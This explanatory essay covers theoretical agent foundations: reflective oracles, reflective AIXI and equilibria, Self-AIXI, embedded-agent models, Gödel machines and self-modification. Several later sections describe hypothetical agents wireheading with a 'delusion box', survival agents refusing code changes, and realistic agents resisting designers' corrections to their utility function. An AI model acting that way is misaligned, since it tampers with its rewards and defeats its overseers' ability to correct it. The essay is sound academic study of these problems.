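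The probability of one half comes from R's threshold. If R used 0.3 as its threshold, the same argument would force R to output 1 with probability exactly 0.3. For some programs, more than one oracle answer is consistent. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and outputs 1 exactly when the answer is yes. The oracle would be consistent if it always answered yes, always answered no, or answered yes with probability 1/2. So there are many reflective oracles, and they give different answers about some programs.

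A program can estimate a probability to any precision by repeated halving, using a yes-or-no answer at each step. For R, the answer at 1/2 is random, but every later answer points back towards 1/2. The program still can't determine with a finite number of questions whether the probability is exactly 1/2 or very slightly above or below. A more elaborate version of R therefore can't recreate the paradox by measuring its own probability first.

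Giving both the predictor and the reversing device access to a reflective oracle removes the contradiction that kept the device out of the predictor's hypothesis class. The true hypothesis then no longer predicts every bit with certainty. It eventually gives each bit a probability close to 1/2, so it loses about one bit per observation, as the predictor does. With the earlier prior weight of 1/1024, the mixture can lose a million bits over a million observations and its total loss will still be within 10 bits of the true hypothesis's.

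### Why a consistent oracle exists

It isn't obvious that one oracle can satisfy the conditions for every program at once, because changing one answer may change what many other programs do. The proof depends on finding a *fixed point*, a point that a rule sends back to itself.

For R alone, the rule takes a supposed probability x that R outputs 1 and returns the probability that R would then output 1. It returns 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 when x is above 1/2. On a graph, this is a step that jumps over the diagonal where input and output are equal. But at x = 1/2 the oracle may use any bias, so the rule allows every output from 0 to 1. These outputs form a vertical line that joins the two halves of the step and crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

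Fallenstein and colleagues apply the same idea to an infinite table, which lists each program's probability of outputting 1 and each question's probability of getting a yes. They define which new tables can follow from a given table. If a program is about to toss a fair coin, its new entry is the average of the old entries for its two possible next states. If it is about to consult the oracle, the average is weighted by the oracle's probabilities of answering yes and no. A question's new entry is 1 if the old entry for the program it asks about is above p, 0 if that entry is below p, and any value from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. A table that can follow from itself describes a reflective oracle. John Nash used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, and an infinite version of the theorem guarantees that at least one such table exists.

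The conditions also cover programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and never finishes with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5, but it can divide the missing 0.2 between the two outputs in any way. This is very useful for an agent like AIXI, because Solomonoff's mixture has missing probability of the same kind.

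The fixed-point proof gives no method for finding a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a program that approximates one. At stage k, the program holds answers to the first k questions, with a precision of 2^(−k). It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks its answers against the results. If it can't extend its answers consistently, it goes back and tries others. There are finitely many possibilities at each stage, so the program returns to any given stage only finitely often, and its answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. A function that a program can approximate in this way, with no known bound on the error at any stage, is called *limit-computable*.

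### AIXI inside its own hypothesis class

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, replaced ordinary programs with oracle programs, which can consult a reflective oracle. The resulting agent, reflective AIXI, chooses actions by the same principle as AIXI, but its hypothesis class contains every world that an oracle program can simulate. The agent can belong to such a world only if it is also an oracle program, so an oracle program must be able to both predict and choose as the agent does.

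An ordinary program can only approximate Solomonoff's mixture from below. An agent with an oracle can ask it about the program that carries out this approximation, and the oracle's answers fill in any missing probability to produce a proper set of forecasts. Leike and colleagues show that the completed mixture is itself an oracle program and still dominates every hypothesis in the class, so the usual limit on its extra loss applies.

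AIXI's choices were out of reach because a program could not determine when its estimates of two actions' values had settled. Reflective AIXI never has to wait for that. Suppose actions a and b have values V(a) and V(b) between 0 and 1. The agent considers a program E that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\,\bigl(V(a)-V(b)+1\bigr)$$

and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If a is worth 0.61 and b is worth 0.60, E outputs 1 with probability 0.505, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes a. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may pick either action, which costs the agent nothing. (E doesn't need exact values. It can draw a random number and calculate the values just precisely enough to see whether the number falls below the required probability.) With more than two actions, the agent compares the best so far with the next one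 on the list.

Reflective AIXI is therefore an oracle program. If it is placed in a world that an oracle program can simulate, another oracle program can simulate the agent and the world together. So its hypothesis class contains worlds that include the agent itself, several copies of it, or other agents of equal power. The agent and its hypothesis class need the same oracle, which avoids the regress that enlarging AIXI's class would ordinarily start.

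Reflective AIXI is easier to compute than AIXI in one sense. Its policy is limit-computable with the oracle that Leike and colleagues constructed. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not limit-computable, although a version allowed to fall slightly short of the maximum reward is.

### Games between equals

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when such agents meet, in the simple case where they know the game and one another's programs, they always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium some reflective oracle produces it. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise. Let y be the probability that the opponent shows heads. Heads is then worth y to the player and tails is worth 1 − y. The program E for this comparison outputs 1 with probability y, and the player shows heads if the oracle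 reports that y is above 1/2. The opponent, who wins if the coins differ, shows tails if the oracle reports that the player's probability of showing heads is above 1/2. The only consistent result is for both to show heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

The oracle, not the agents' programs, determines which equilibrium the agents reach. For example, two drivers choosing a side of the road can both keep left, both keep right, or both toss a coin. Agents that can consistently predict their equals don't necessarily cooperate. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so these agents, which judge actions purely by their effects, defect even against exact copies.

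Agents usually have to learn how others behave. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if each player in an infinitely repeated game gives nonzero prior probability to the strategies the others actually use, and responds as well as possible to its beliefs, their play eventually comes close to an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. It is difficult to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. This is known as the grain of truth problem.

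It is easy to find a small class of strategies that contains the best response for a player who expects an opponent from the same class. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such class consists of the strategies that cooperate until some round t or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. But Leike and colleagues point out that if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the class.

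The strategies that oracle programs can carry out form a much larger class that does work. It contains every computable strategy and the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face. Leike and colleagues said that the 1993 theorem then applied immediately. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the earlier paper had neither explicitly constructed the class nor proved the claim. It had also unnecessarily assumed that players must know that the others are Bayesian.

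The 2025 paper fills the gap for repeated games in which each player knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's moves. With probability 1, from some time on, the players act almost as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium. If the players of matching pennies care almost entirely about the current round, they end up showing heads about half the time. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players approach, so patient players of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma might settle into cooperation backed by the threat of retaliation, or into permanent defection.

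Several older theorems had suggested that no interesting class could work. Dean Foster and Peyton Young, for instance, considered games in which small random numbers are added to the payoffs. A rational player of matching pennies randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same, and after a random adjustment the chance of an exact tie is zero. Without randomising, the players either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class doesn't allow adjustments by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle, through the way it shares out missing probability, can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. This answers the mathematical objection, but it also shows how much the result depends on the oracle, since real players have nothing that would keep them so precisely indifferent.

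If players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues imagine two Bayesian players of matching pennies who don't know the rules. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three and the second wins one in three, although either could win every round by changing its routine. Neither does, because each gives a high prior probability to worlds where any departure from its routine brings a reward of 0 forever. If that probability is 0.9, the expected reward from departing is at most 0.1 per round, which is less than the 1/3 the second player already gets. Both players predict the rewards they receive very well, but neither learns that it could change its routine without being penalized.

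Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a long stretch as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. It therefore sometimes tries actions that a strict maximiser would consider too risky. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players do this, the probability that each one's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1 in any computable game, even if the players start unaware that the others exist. The strategies are also limit-computable.

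This is a strong result, but it has limits. It does not guarantee that the agents learn what would have followed from moves that nobody makes, and it puts no bound on how long they take to learn. It also defines optimality relative to the position an agent has reached. If a random experiment has left an agent with a reward of 0 whatever it does, the agent still counts as optimal. An embedded agent that crushed itself with an anvil during an experiment could therefore satisfy the theorem.

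All these results about equals also require the players to use the same oracle. If the two drivers had different oracles, each could expect the other to keep to its own side and they would still collide. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general. They think it makes sense for an agent predicting itself, and suggest more speculatively that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

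### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI plans by assuming that it will make the best choice at every future step. In 2023, Elliot Catt, Hutter and others proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its later choices instead. It has one mixture ξ over possible worlds and another, ζ, over the policies that it might itself be following. After a history h, it takes the action

$$a^*\in\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi,\zeta}\Bigl[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h\,a\Bigr],$$

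where the r's are rewards and the γ's say how much each future reward counts. ξ supplies the predicted percepts and ζ the predicted actions. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every step, but this one has only the first. The idea came from learning programs that search through many possible plans and then train a model on the results, so that later searches can be shorter. Self-AIXI is the extreme case, in which the model replaces the search. Wyeth and colleagues see a resemblance to human planning, since people make plans without knowing for certain what they will end up doing.

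The 2023 paper argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's if Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class of policies over which ζ is defined, but it gave no example of such a class. Reflective oracles provide one, because Self-AIXI also chooses by comparing values, which an oracle program can do.

In July 2025, Wyeth proposed a closely related agent called self-reflective AIXI. Like joint AIXI, it has a single mixture over whole histories of actions and percepts, but its hypotheses are oracle programs. Joint AIXI could fail to learn because its own choices lay outside its hypothesis class. Self-reflective AIXI's hypothesis class includes its choices, so the ordinary convergence theorem covers its predictions of both its actions and its percepts. Wyeth also shows that using one mixture or two makes little difference, since each option dominates the other up to a constant factor. If that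 factor is 2²⁰, for example, their total losses never differ by more than 20 bits. An agent can start with either separate or joint beliefs about itself and the world and still learn whether the two are connected.

Self-reflective AIXI predicts its own behaviour, so it can learn to stay out of the radioactive room. But unlike hardened AIXI, it won't learn to choose left in order to go right when faulty wiring swaps the two. It considers only which movement it wants, so it chooses right and the robot goes left. Wyeth thinks this is fairly reasonable, since a decision theory is meant to identify the best action for an agent that controls its actions.

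The island swimmer in "Sink or swim" pays for the same flexibility. With the same rewards as before, if it expects to let itself sink with probability d, jumping in is worth

$$10(1-d)-100d = 10-110d,$$

which is positive only if d is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses, that it always swims and that it sinks half of the time. If it gives the second a probability of 5 per cent, d is 0.025 and jumping is worth 7.25. It jumps, swims across, and becomes slightly more confident in itself. If it gives the second hypothesis a probability of 30 per cent, d is 0.15 and jumping is worth −6.5, so it stays ashore. The two agents swim equally well, and only their priors differ.

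AIXI would jump in either case, because it assumes that it will act sensibly in the future. It would also jump if the water really did interfere with its controls, as the radiation did. Wyeth suspects that the trade-off is inherent, since an agent that can learn to distrust itself when it should can also do so by mistake.

The Self-AIXI paper handled this problem with a technical assumption called "reasonable off-policy". Wyeth objects that this essentially assumes the conclusion. In the swimmer's case, the assumption amounts to the swimmer knowing that it would swim without ever having been in the water. Wyeth proposed a clearer replacement, a theorem based on self-trust. In a deterministic world, if the agent is sufficiently certain of how the world works and that it will keep choosing by its present rule, its rewards should come within ε of the best possible.

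Wyeth has since marked this theorem as broken. The proof treats the agent's estimates as if they assumed the best choice at every later step, but the agent can underestimate actions that it never takes. The swimmer shows how this might happen even with almost complete self-trust. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure that it will follow its own policy of staying ashore. To work out the value of jumping, it has to suppose that it jumps. Under the favoured hypothesis it never jumps, so Bayes' rule discards that hypothesis, and the forecast of what happens in the water comes entirely from the hypotheses that shared the other 0.1 per cent. If those hypotheses give sinking a probability above 1/11, the agent stays ashore, as it predicted, even though that is a poor policy.

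Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but thinks it may be possible to repair it with "cooperative" oracles, which are reflective oracles specially chosen from the many possible ones. If such an agent read its own source code, it would presumably become almost certain of what it was going to do, and would then have to evaluate the alternatives by supposing something it considers nearly impossible. The mixture gives every finite history some probability, so the calculation never divides by zero, but Wyeth leaves open what the agent would do.

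### Cooperation between similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues apply self-prediction to groups of agents. Each hypothesis an agent considers is a complete universe, including the agent itself, other agents and how they learn. The most general version combines Self-AIXI's self-prediction with a reflective oracle and a Solomonoff-style prior that gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. The resulting class of hypotheses includes every computable universe, and Meulemans and colleagues show that it satisfies the grain-of-truth condition for universes containing these agents. The agents can therefore predict one another consistently, however deeply they reason about each other's reasoning.

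Since the agent is part of each hypothesis, its own behaviour can be evidence about other agents. Two agents might behave alike because they were built from the same base model, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues measure this similarity by how much information the agent's policy carries about the rest of the universe, which may contain other agents. They prove that this information is always positive under a Solomonoff prior, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description.

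A positive amount may still be very small. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to write down, and an instruction to use it a second time takes 20. A universe with two copies then has a far higher prior probability than one where the second program is any other particular 1,000-bit program. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of that length, and together they could outweigh the copy by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. So an agent would need a good deal of evidence before it treated another agent as a copy of itself.

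For the Prisoner's Dilemma, it's possible to work out how much similarity is enough. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability s, and otherwise cooperates with some probability c that does not depend on what the agent does. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating is worth 2s + (1 − s)2c and defecting is worth s + (1 − s)(1 + 2c). The difference is

$$2s-1,$$

so an agent that treats its choice as evidence cooperates when s is above 1/2. With an identical twin s is 1, so it cooperates, as Meulemans and colleagues claim. With a slightly similar stranger it defects.

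Meulemans and colleagues define an *embedded equilibrium* to describe where such agents end up. In this equilibrium, each policy is the best available given the real similarities between the agents. In a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, each policy need only be best given that agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about similarity. They prove that their agents converge to within ε of the subjective kind. A subjective embedded equilibrium can include cooperation that ordinary Nash equilibrium excludes, but cooperation isn't guaranteed. If both players defect for a thousand rounds, the hypothesis that they are copies and the hypothesis that they are two unrelated defectors fit the record equally well. An agent that initially favoured the second hypothesis would still favour it, and would see no reason to try cooperating.

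Unlike agents that cooperate by proof, agents of this kind don't need to read each other's code. They rely on an estimate of how likely the other agent is to act as they do, so their cooperation is only as secure as that estimate.

### Equals without hardware

No physical computer contains a reflective oracle. Limit-computability means a program could approach one, but the program would not indicate when its answers had become reliable. Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence, but grants that assuming them is unrealistic and that the theory will eventually have to do without them.

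Agents with a reflective oracle can't get better at thinking by upgrading their hardware, because the oracle answers in one step whatever processor they use. The theory can still represent a world in which someone replaces an agent's processor, and the agent can predict what the new machine will do. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement helps the agent to find the next.

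## How can a hardware change be modelled as an agent's own choice?

An agent with a reflective oracle gains nothing from a faster processor. A theory that treats a hardware change as an agent's own choice has to represent what the agent's machine will do after the change, including the possibility that it might stop working.

### A risky upgrade

Suppose an agent has n steps left and earns 1 per step with its present machine. It could instead spend three steps, earning nothing, on installing a better processor. With probability 0.9 the installation succeeds, and the agent earns 2 per step from then on. Otherwise the installation destroys the agent, which earns nothing more. On average, upgrading is worth

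$$0.9\times 2(n-3)+0.1\times 0=1.8(n-3),$$

while carrying on as before is worth n. Upgrading is better when 1.8(n − 3) is greater than n, which happens when n is above 6.75. With six steps left, upgrading is worth 5.4 and carrying on is worth 6. With seven, the figures are 7.2 and 7, so the agent should upgrade if it has at least seven steps left.

An outside agent such as AIXI can calculate this sum correctly. AIXI's formula takes a maximum over its actions at every later step, even after a failed installation. If every action after the failure brings a reward of 0, the maximum is also 0, and AIXI gets 1.8(n − 3). But as with the anvil, AIXI has only modelled a world where its actions make no difference, without modelling the loss of its own control.

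The mistake starts to matter if the broken machine can still move. Suppose a failed installation leaves a damaged processor that keeps repeating a harmful movement, which loses 5 per step, although the right movement would still earn 1. With n steps left, upgrading is then worth 1.8(n − 3) − 0.5(n − 3) = 1.3(n − 3), which exceeds the n earned without upgrading only from n = 14. AIXI assumes that it will make the right movement even after a failure, so it values upgrading at 1.9(n − 3) and upgrades from n = 7. With ten steps left, it expects 13.3 from upgrading, but the upgrade is worth only 9.1, less than the 10 it would earn by keeping its old processor.

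Correcting the calculation would mean replacing the maximum after a failure with the damaged machine's behaviour, but AIXI's formula has no place for this. Hardened AIXI could treat the harmful movement as a fault in the world and learn the right value, but only if an undamaged machine keeps recalculating its choices, and the upgrade puts that machine at risk.

### Letting the world run the agent

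In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring remove the protected tape in stages, beginning with an agent that has limited time and memory. At each step, the agent's program must produce an action and the next step's program within a fixed number of computing steps and l̃ bits of memory. If it overruns, default values replace the action and the next program. This agent can rewrite its software, but it can't give itself more memory or speed.

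The next stage moves the agent's program and memory into the world. The program now only proposes its replacement, and the world returns the program that will run next. This may be the proposed program, but an engineer may have installed a better one, or a falling anvil may have damaged the memory. The agent can in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI cannot. But a separate, infinitely fast device still runs the program, so a faster processor has no value yet.

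The final version gets rid of that device, and the world carries out the agent's calculations along with everything else. Orseau and Ring define the best agent as

$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t}):=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

The string π_t contains all the bits that make up the agent at step t, including its code, its memory and anything its sensors have just written there. The agent's history is written π_{<t} if it stops before step t and π_{1:t} if it includes step t. The environment ρ gives the probability of each possible next string, given all the earlier ones. The utility function u scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and the weights γ_t, which sum to 1, determine how much each step counts. V is the weighted sum of expected utility over the agent's possible futures. The set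 Π^l̃ contains all programs of at most l̃ bits, and the best agent is the program in this set with the highest V.

The limit l̃ applies only to the first program. Without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret l̃ as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. After the first step, the agent's size depends on what happens in the world, so an agent that starts with a million bits can acquire a memory module and grow. The formula needs no separate limit on computing time, because ρ already determines how much computation the agent's hardware performs between steps. Orseau and Ring consider it an advantage of the model that an agent can improve the physical device it runs on as well as its policy.

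In the upgrade example, π_t could describe a working old machine, a working new one or a heap of scrap. After an attempted installation, ρ gives the new machine a probability of 0.9 and the scrap 0.1. ρ also describes what happens next, whether the scrap lies still or keeps making harmful movements. V contains no maximum, so calculating it doesn't require the assumption that good actions will follow a failed installation.

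The definition maximises only over the agent's first program. Orseau and Ring accept that, strictly speaking, only the people or processes that write this program make a choice. The best first program may still be one that decides for itself whether to upgrade. Suppose its designers think it equally likely that the agent will have 5 or 20 steps. A program that never upgrades earns 12.5 on average, and one that always upgrades earns (3.6 + 30.6)/2 = 17.1. A program that checks how many steps it has before deciding earns (5 + 30.6)/2 = 17.8, the most of the three. If checking uses up a step, however, its average falls to (4 + 28.8)/2 = 16.4, and the best program upgrades without checking.

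Orseau and Ring handle self-reference in the same way. An embedded agent's calculations change the world, so a full calculation of an action's consequences would have to include itself. Their definition compares programs by how well they do in the world, and leaves open how a program should deal with this problem. The best program reasons about itself only as much as is worthwhile.

They also describe an agent in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which simple rules determine each cell's next state from its neighbours' states. The starting program fills a square of cells. The agent gets a utility of 1 for as long as one pattern inside the square, its "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best program keeps the heart intact for the greatest expected number of steps. It might learn to dodge gliders or build something to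 stop them. Soon there may be no clear boundary between the agent and the grid, and the agent may drift away from the square where it started.

### Mortality, false rewards and unreliable memory

Before Ring and Orseau let the world compute the agent, they studied what happens when the world can only read or change the agent's code. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, they recall that agents in a companion paper from 2011 could modify themselves. This made these agents mortal in the sense that they could rewrite their code so that they no longer pursued their utility.

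An agent may have good reason to disable itself. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment in which an agent is offered an extremely high reward for turning itself into something that only repeats a default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts. Suppose the reward is 1,000, the agent would otherwise earn 100, and it will earn nothing if the offer turns out to be false. It should accept whenever it thinks the offer is more than 10 per cent likely to be true. At 20 per cent it accepts, even though there is an 80 per cent chance that it will disable itself and earn nothing.

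Ring and Orseau then allowed the world to write to the agent's code as well as read it. They also gave the agent a "delusion box", which alters observations before they reach the agent. This amounts to letting the agent rewire its own sensors. They compared agents that seek reward, a specific goal, correct predictions or knowledge.

A reward-seeking agent can set the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If P is the probability that the box exists and r̄ is the average reward the agent expects without using it, trying the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds

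$$\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With an average reward of 0.6, this happens at a probability of about 71 per cent. Ring and Orseau argue that goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents would also use the box. A knowledge-seeking agent would not use it consistently, because it would learn little from observations it had written itself.

Once a reward-seeking agent's reward is always 1, the only thing it can still lose is the code that keeps the box running. Ring and Orseau argue that it then behaves like a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its code is the same as at the start and 0 otherwise. They present these results as arguments, not rigorous theorems. The survival argument covers a simple case, in which the agent can only stay as it is or become a "simpleton" that sets the box to report 0. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* proposes that agents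 which learn models of their own value calculations could avoid corrupting the source of their rewards.

Survival agents are very cautious about experiments. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores it. Once the agent considers this world likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed. By the same definition, a survival agent would refuse any upgrade that rewrote its code, even if the new code were much better. It might accept a faster processor that ran the old code unchanged, if the installation were safe enough.

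An upgrade can also damage the agent's record of its past. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring adapt Solomonoff's prior to give the probability that a memory is in a given state. They show that it is hard to get guarantees about whether a memory is trustworthy, even with infinite computing power, and that in some worlds only truly random behaviour is optimal.

Randomness can help an agent whose memory is unreliable. Suppose a robot must go straight at one junction and turn at the next, but the junctions look identical and something wipes its memory in between. If it follows a fixed rule, it does the same thing at both junctions and always fails. If it instead decides by tossing a coin at each junction, it succeeds a quarter of the time. With a reliable memory, it could count the junctions instead.

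### Proving that a change is worthwhile

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that modifies itself in a different way. One part of the program deals with the world and could be any existing learning program. The other part searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would lead to higher expected utility than leaving the program alone. When it finds one, the Gödel machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

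The machine's axioms describe its starting program, its utility function and what its designers know about the world. They also describe its hardware by stating how each operation changes the machine's state. One of Schmidhuber's example axioms describes a 64-bit register that holds the position of the next instruction. It states that the number in the register goes up by one at every time step of the machine's life, unless it would overflow or the program is about to jump elsewhere. From axioms like this, the proof searcher can work out what any program would do on the machine, including the proof searcher itself.

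Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, gives the statement that the machine must prove as

$$u\bigl[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\bigr]>u\bigl[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\bigr].$$

The left side is the expected utility if the machine starts the rewrite at time t₁, when the machine is in state s(t₁) and the world is in state Env(t₁). The right side is the expected utility if the machine continues its proof search instead, which takes into account every better rewrite it might find later. So if the axioms are consistent, a rewrite that passes the test is better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality.

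Suppose a Gödel machine faces the risky upgrade, and its axioms include the chances and rewards. It has to compare upgrading now with upgrading later and with never upgrading. If it works for one more step and then upgrades, it can expect a reward of 1 + 1.8(n − 4). This is 0.8 less than the 1.8(n − 3) it can expect from upgrading now, so waiting is worse. But the search for a proof takes time. A machine that starts searching with seven steps left and takes one step to find a proof will have only six left, too few for the upgrade to be worthwhile. The statement therefore refers to a future time t₁, which must leave enough time to check the proof and make the switch.

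Schmidhuber saw no reason why a Gödel machine shouldn't improve its own hardware. If it knew it would last 100 years, it might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster computers. If it received no reward during those ten years, the new computers would have to raise its yearly reward by more than a ninth. But Orseau and Ring claim that a Gödel machine, as currently defined, can neither predict nor control changes to the device that computes it.

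Whether a Gödel machine can reason about a hardware change seems to depend on the kind of hardware. It can reason about a second computer that it builds nearby and consults through its ordinary inputs, because that computer is just another object in the world. Replacing its own processor is harder. If the new processor completes two instructions per cycle, the register goes up by two, which violates an axiom that was supposed to hold for the machine's whole life. A machine that kept the axiom could then prove false statements about its own next step.

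Its designers could avoid this by writing axioms that cover several processors and how one might replace another. They could also allow for faults. Schmidhuber suggests that, because any physical machine makes errors, a realistic version would use probabilistic hardware and accept theorems that hold only with a certain probability. In either case, the designers have to anticipate the kind of change. A Gödel machine also has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful, however good it is. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) combines this demand for proof with a model like Orseau and Ring's, which raises the problem of trusting a successor's proofs.

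### Present goals and later goals

A change to an agent's machine can also change what the agent pursues. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent that can rewrite itself would do so. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. They also count physical accidents, such as a Mars rover damaging its computer by driving into a rock, as policy changes.

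The model depends on how the agent evaluates the future. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but assumes it will keep following its present policy whatever modifications it makes. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its later actions from the policy it will have after any modifications.

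Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives 1. Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A constant utility of x per step is then worth x/(1 − 0.9) = 10x in total. If the agent can earn 0.5 per step by playing properly, its future is worth 5. The hedonistic agent calculates that its future would be worth 10 under the new utility function, so it makes the change.

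The realistic agent predicts that after the change it would no longer care about winning. If careless play earned 0.1 per step, the agent's future would be worth only 1 under its current utility function, so it keeps that function. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing properly either way, so it values both options at 5 and might choose either.

| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Expected source of later actions | Attitude to self-modification |
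|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later | Present or later policy | Changes its goal to one that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Present | Present policy | Indifferent, so may damage itself |
| Realistic | Present | Later policy | Makes only harmless changes |

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally in the situations that actually arise. Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, which left open whether others might make harmful changes.

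Outside agents are usually ignorant in this sense, which explains AIXI's mistake about the damaged processor. An ignorant agent values that upgrade at 1.9(n − 3) because it assumes that its old policy will continue after the failure. A realistic agent uses the damaged machine's policy in its calculation and values the upgrade at 1.3(n − 3). But the agent in this model always gets the policy it selects. To include a risky installation, the world must determine which policy the agent ends up with, as in Orseau and Ring's model.

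The theorem is less useful for explaining how an agent could gain from new hardware, because it assumes that the agent's first policy is already the best possible. Everitt and colleagues mention that some changes might reduce computing time without affecting behaviour, but their model doesn't penalise computing time. The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. They would like the agent to be able to learn these effects instead.

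If the designers of a realistic agent make a mistake in its utility function and try to correct it, the agent will resist. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, the agent may modify itself to stop learning, because it judges that plan by its current utility function. It may also remove its habit of exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility. An agent that upgraded its hardware might therefore use the upgrade to make its current goals permanent, including any mistakes in them.

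### A world with computers in it

Botworld, the world in which a trader inspects its customer's memory, is a cellular automaton. Its robots move around a grid, and each carries a small computer that is also part of the grid. Robots can read the memory of other robots, destroy them, and build new ones out of parts. A robot that finds a faster processor can build another robot around it and give the new robot a copy of its own program. Changing hardware in Botworld is therefore an ordinary action, like picking something up. Orseau and Ring's formula leaves ρ unspecified, but Botworld's rules are written out in full, so a researcher can run an agent and see what happens to it.

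Botworld also shows that an agent may need to modify itself for reasons other than becoming more capable. Installing the program that the trader requires would be worthwhile for the customer even if it replaced a more intelligent program, because of what the trader does after reading it. A model in which agents rewrite themselves only to make better decisions from the same position would miss this benefit.

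### Is the model too general?

Orseau and Ring's definition covers agents that get faster, lose their memory, break down or merge with their surroundings, and that share the world with any number of other agents. They argue that this generality allows questions that don't arise in the standard framework, where the agent exists from the first step: which part of the world counts as the agent, what it means for that part to die, and what sort of world would have been likely to produce it. They also claim that their equation exactly describes the goal of anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do at least as wide a range of things as a person.

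Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions makes a useful theory of intelligence. Their doubt concerns the most embedded version, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. One of Orseau and Ring's results illustrates the difficulty. Once the world contains the agent's code, rewards can depend on that code, so for any agent there is a world that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No reward-seeking agent can therefore do as well in the long run as every other agent in all worlds. AIXI's environments can't single it out in this way, because they receive only its actions.

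Proving useful theorems would require further assumptions about ρ to rule out such worlds. Orseau and Ring admit that they know very little about the real universe's ρ. They note that it allows intelligent agents to last for long periods, partly because their skulls protect them, and they hope to learn more about what the equation needs. They also grant that their framework might be a step backwards for narrow AI (programs built for one kind of task), because it hides the exchange of actions and observations and makes an agent's behaviour harder to reason about.

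The upgrade example has the same weakness. The formula gives the right answer for a risky installation, and even for a damaged machine that keeps moving, but only after someone supplies the 0.9 chance of success and the rewards that follow. A real agent would have to estimate these with its old processor, and might get only one attempt. The formula can rank programs by how well they would estimate them, but it gives no method for finding a good program.

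## What can better hardware give an agent?

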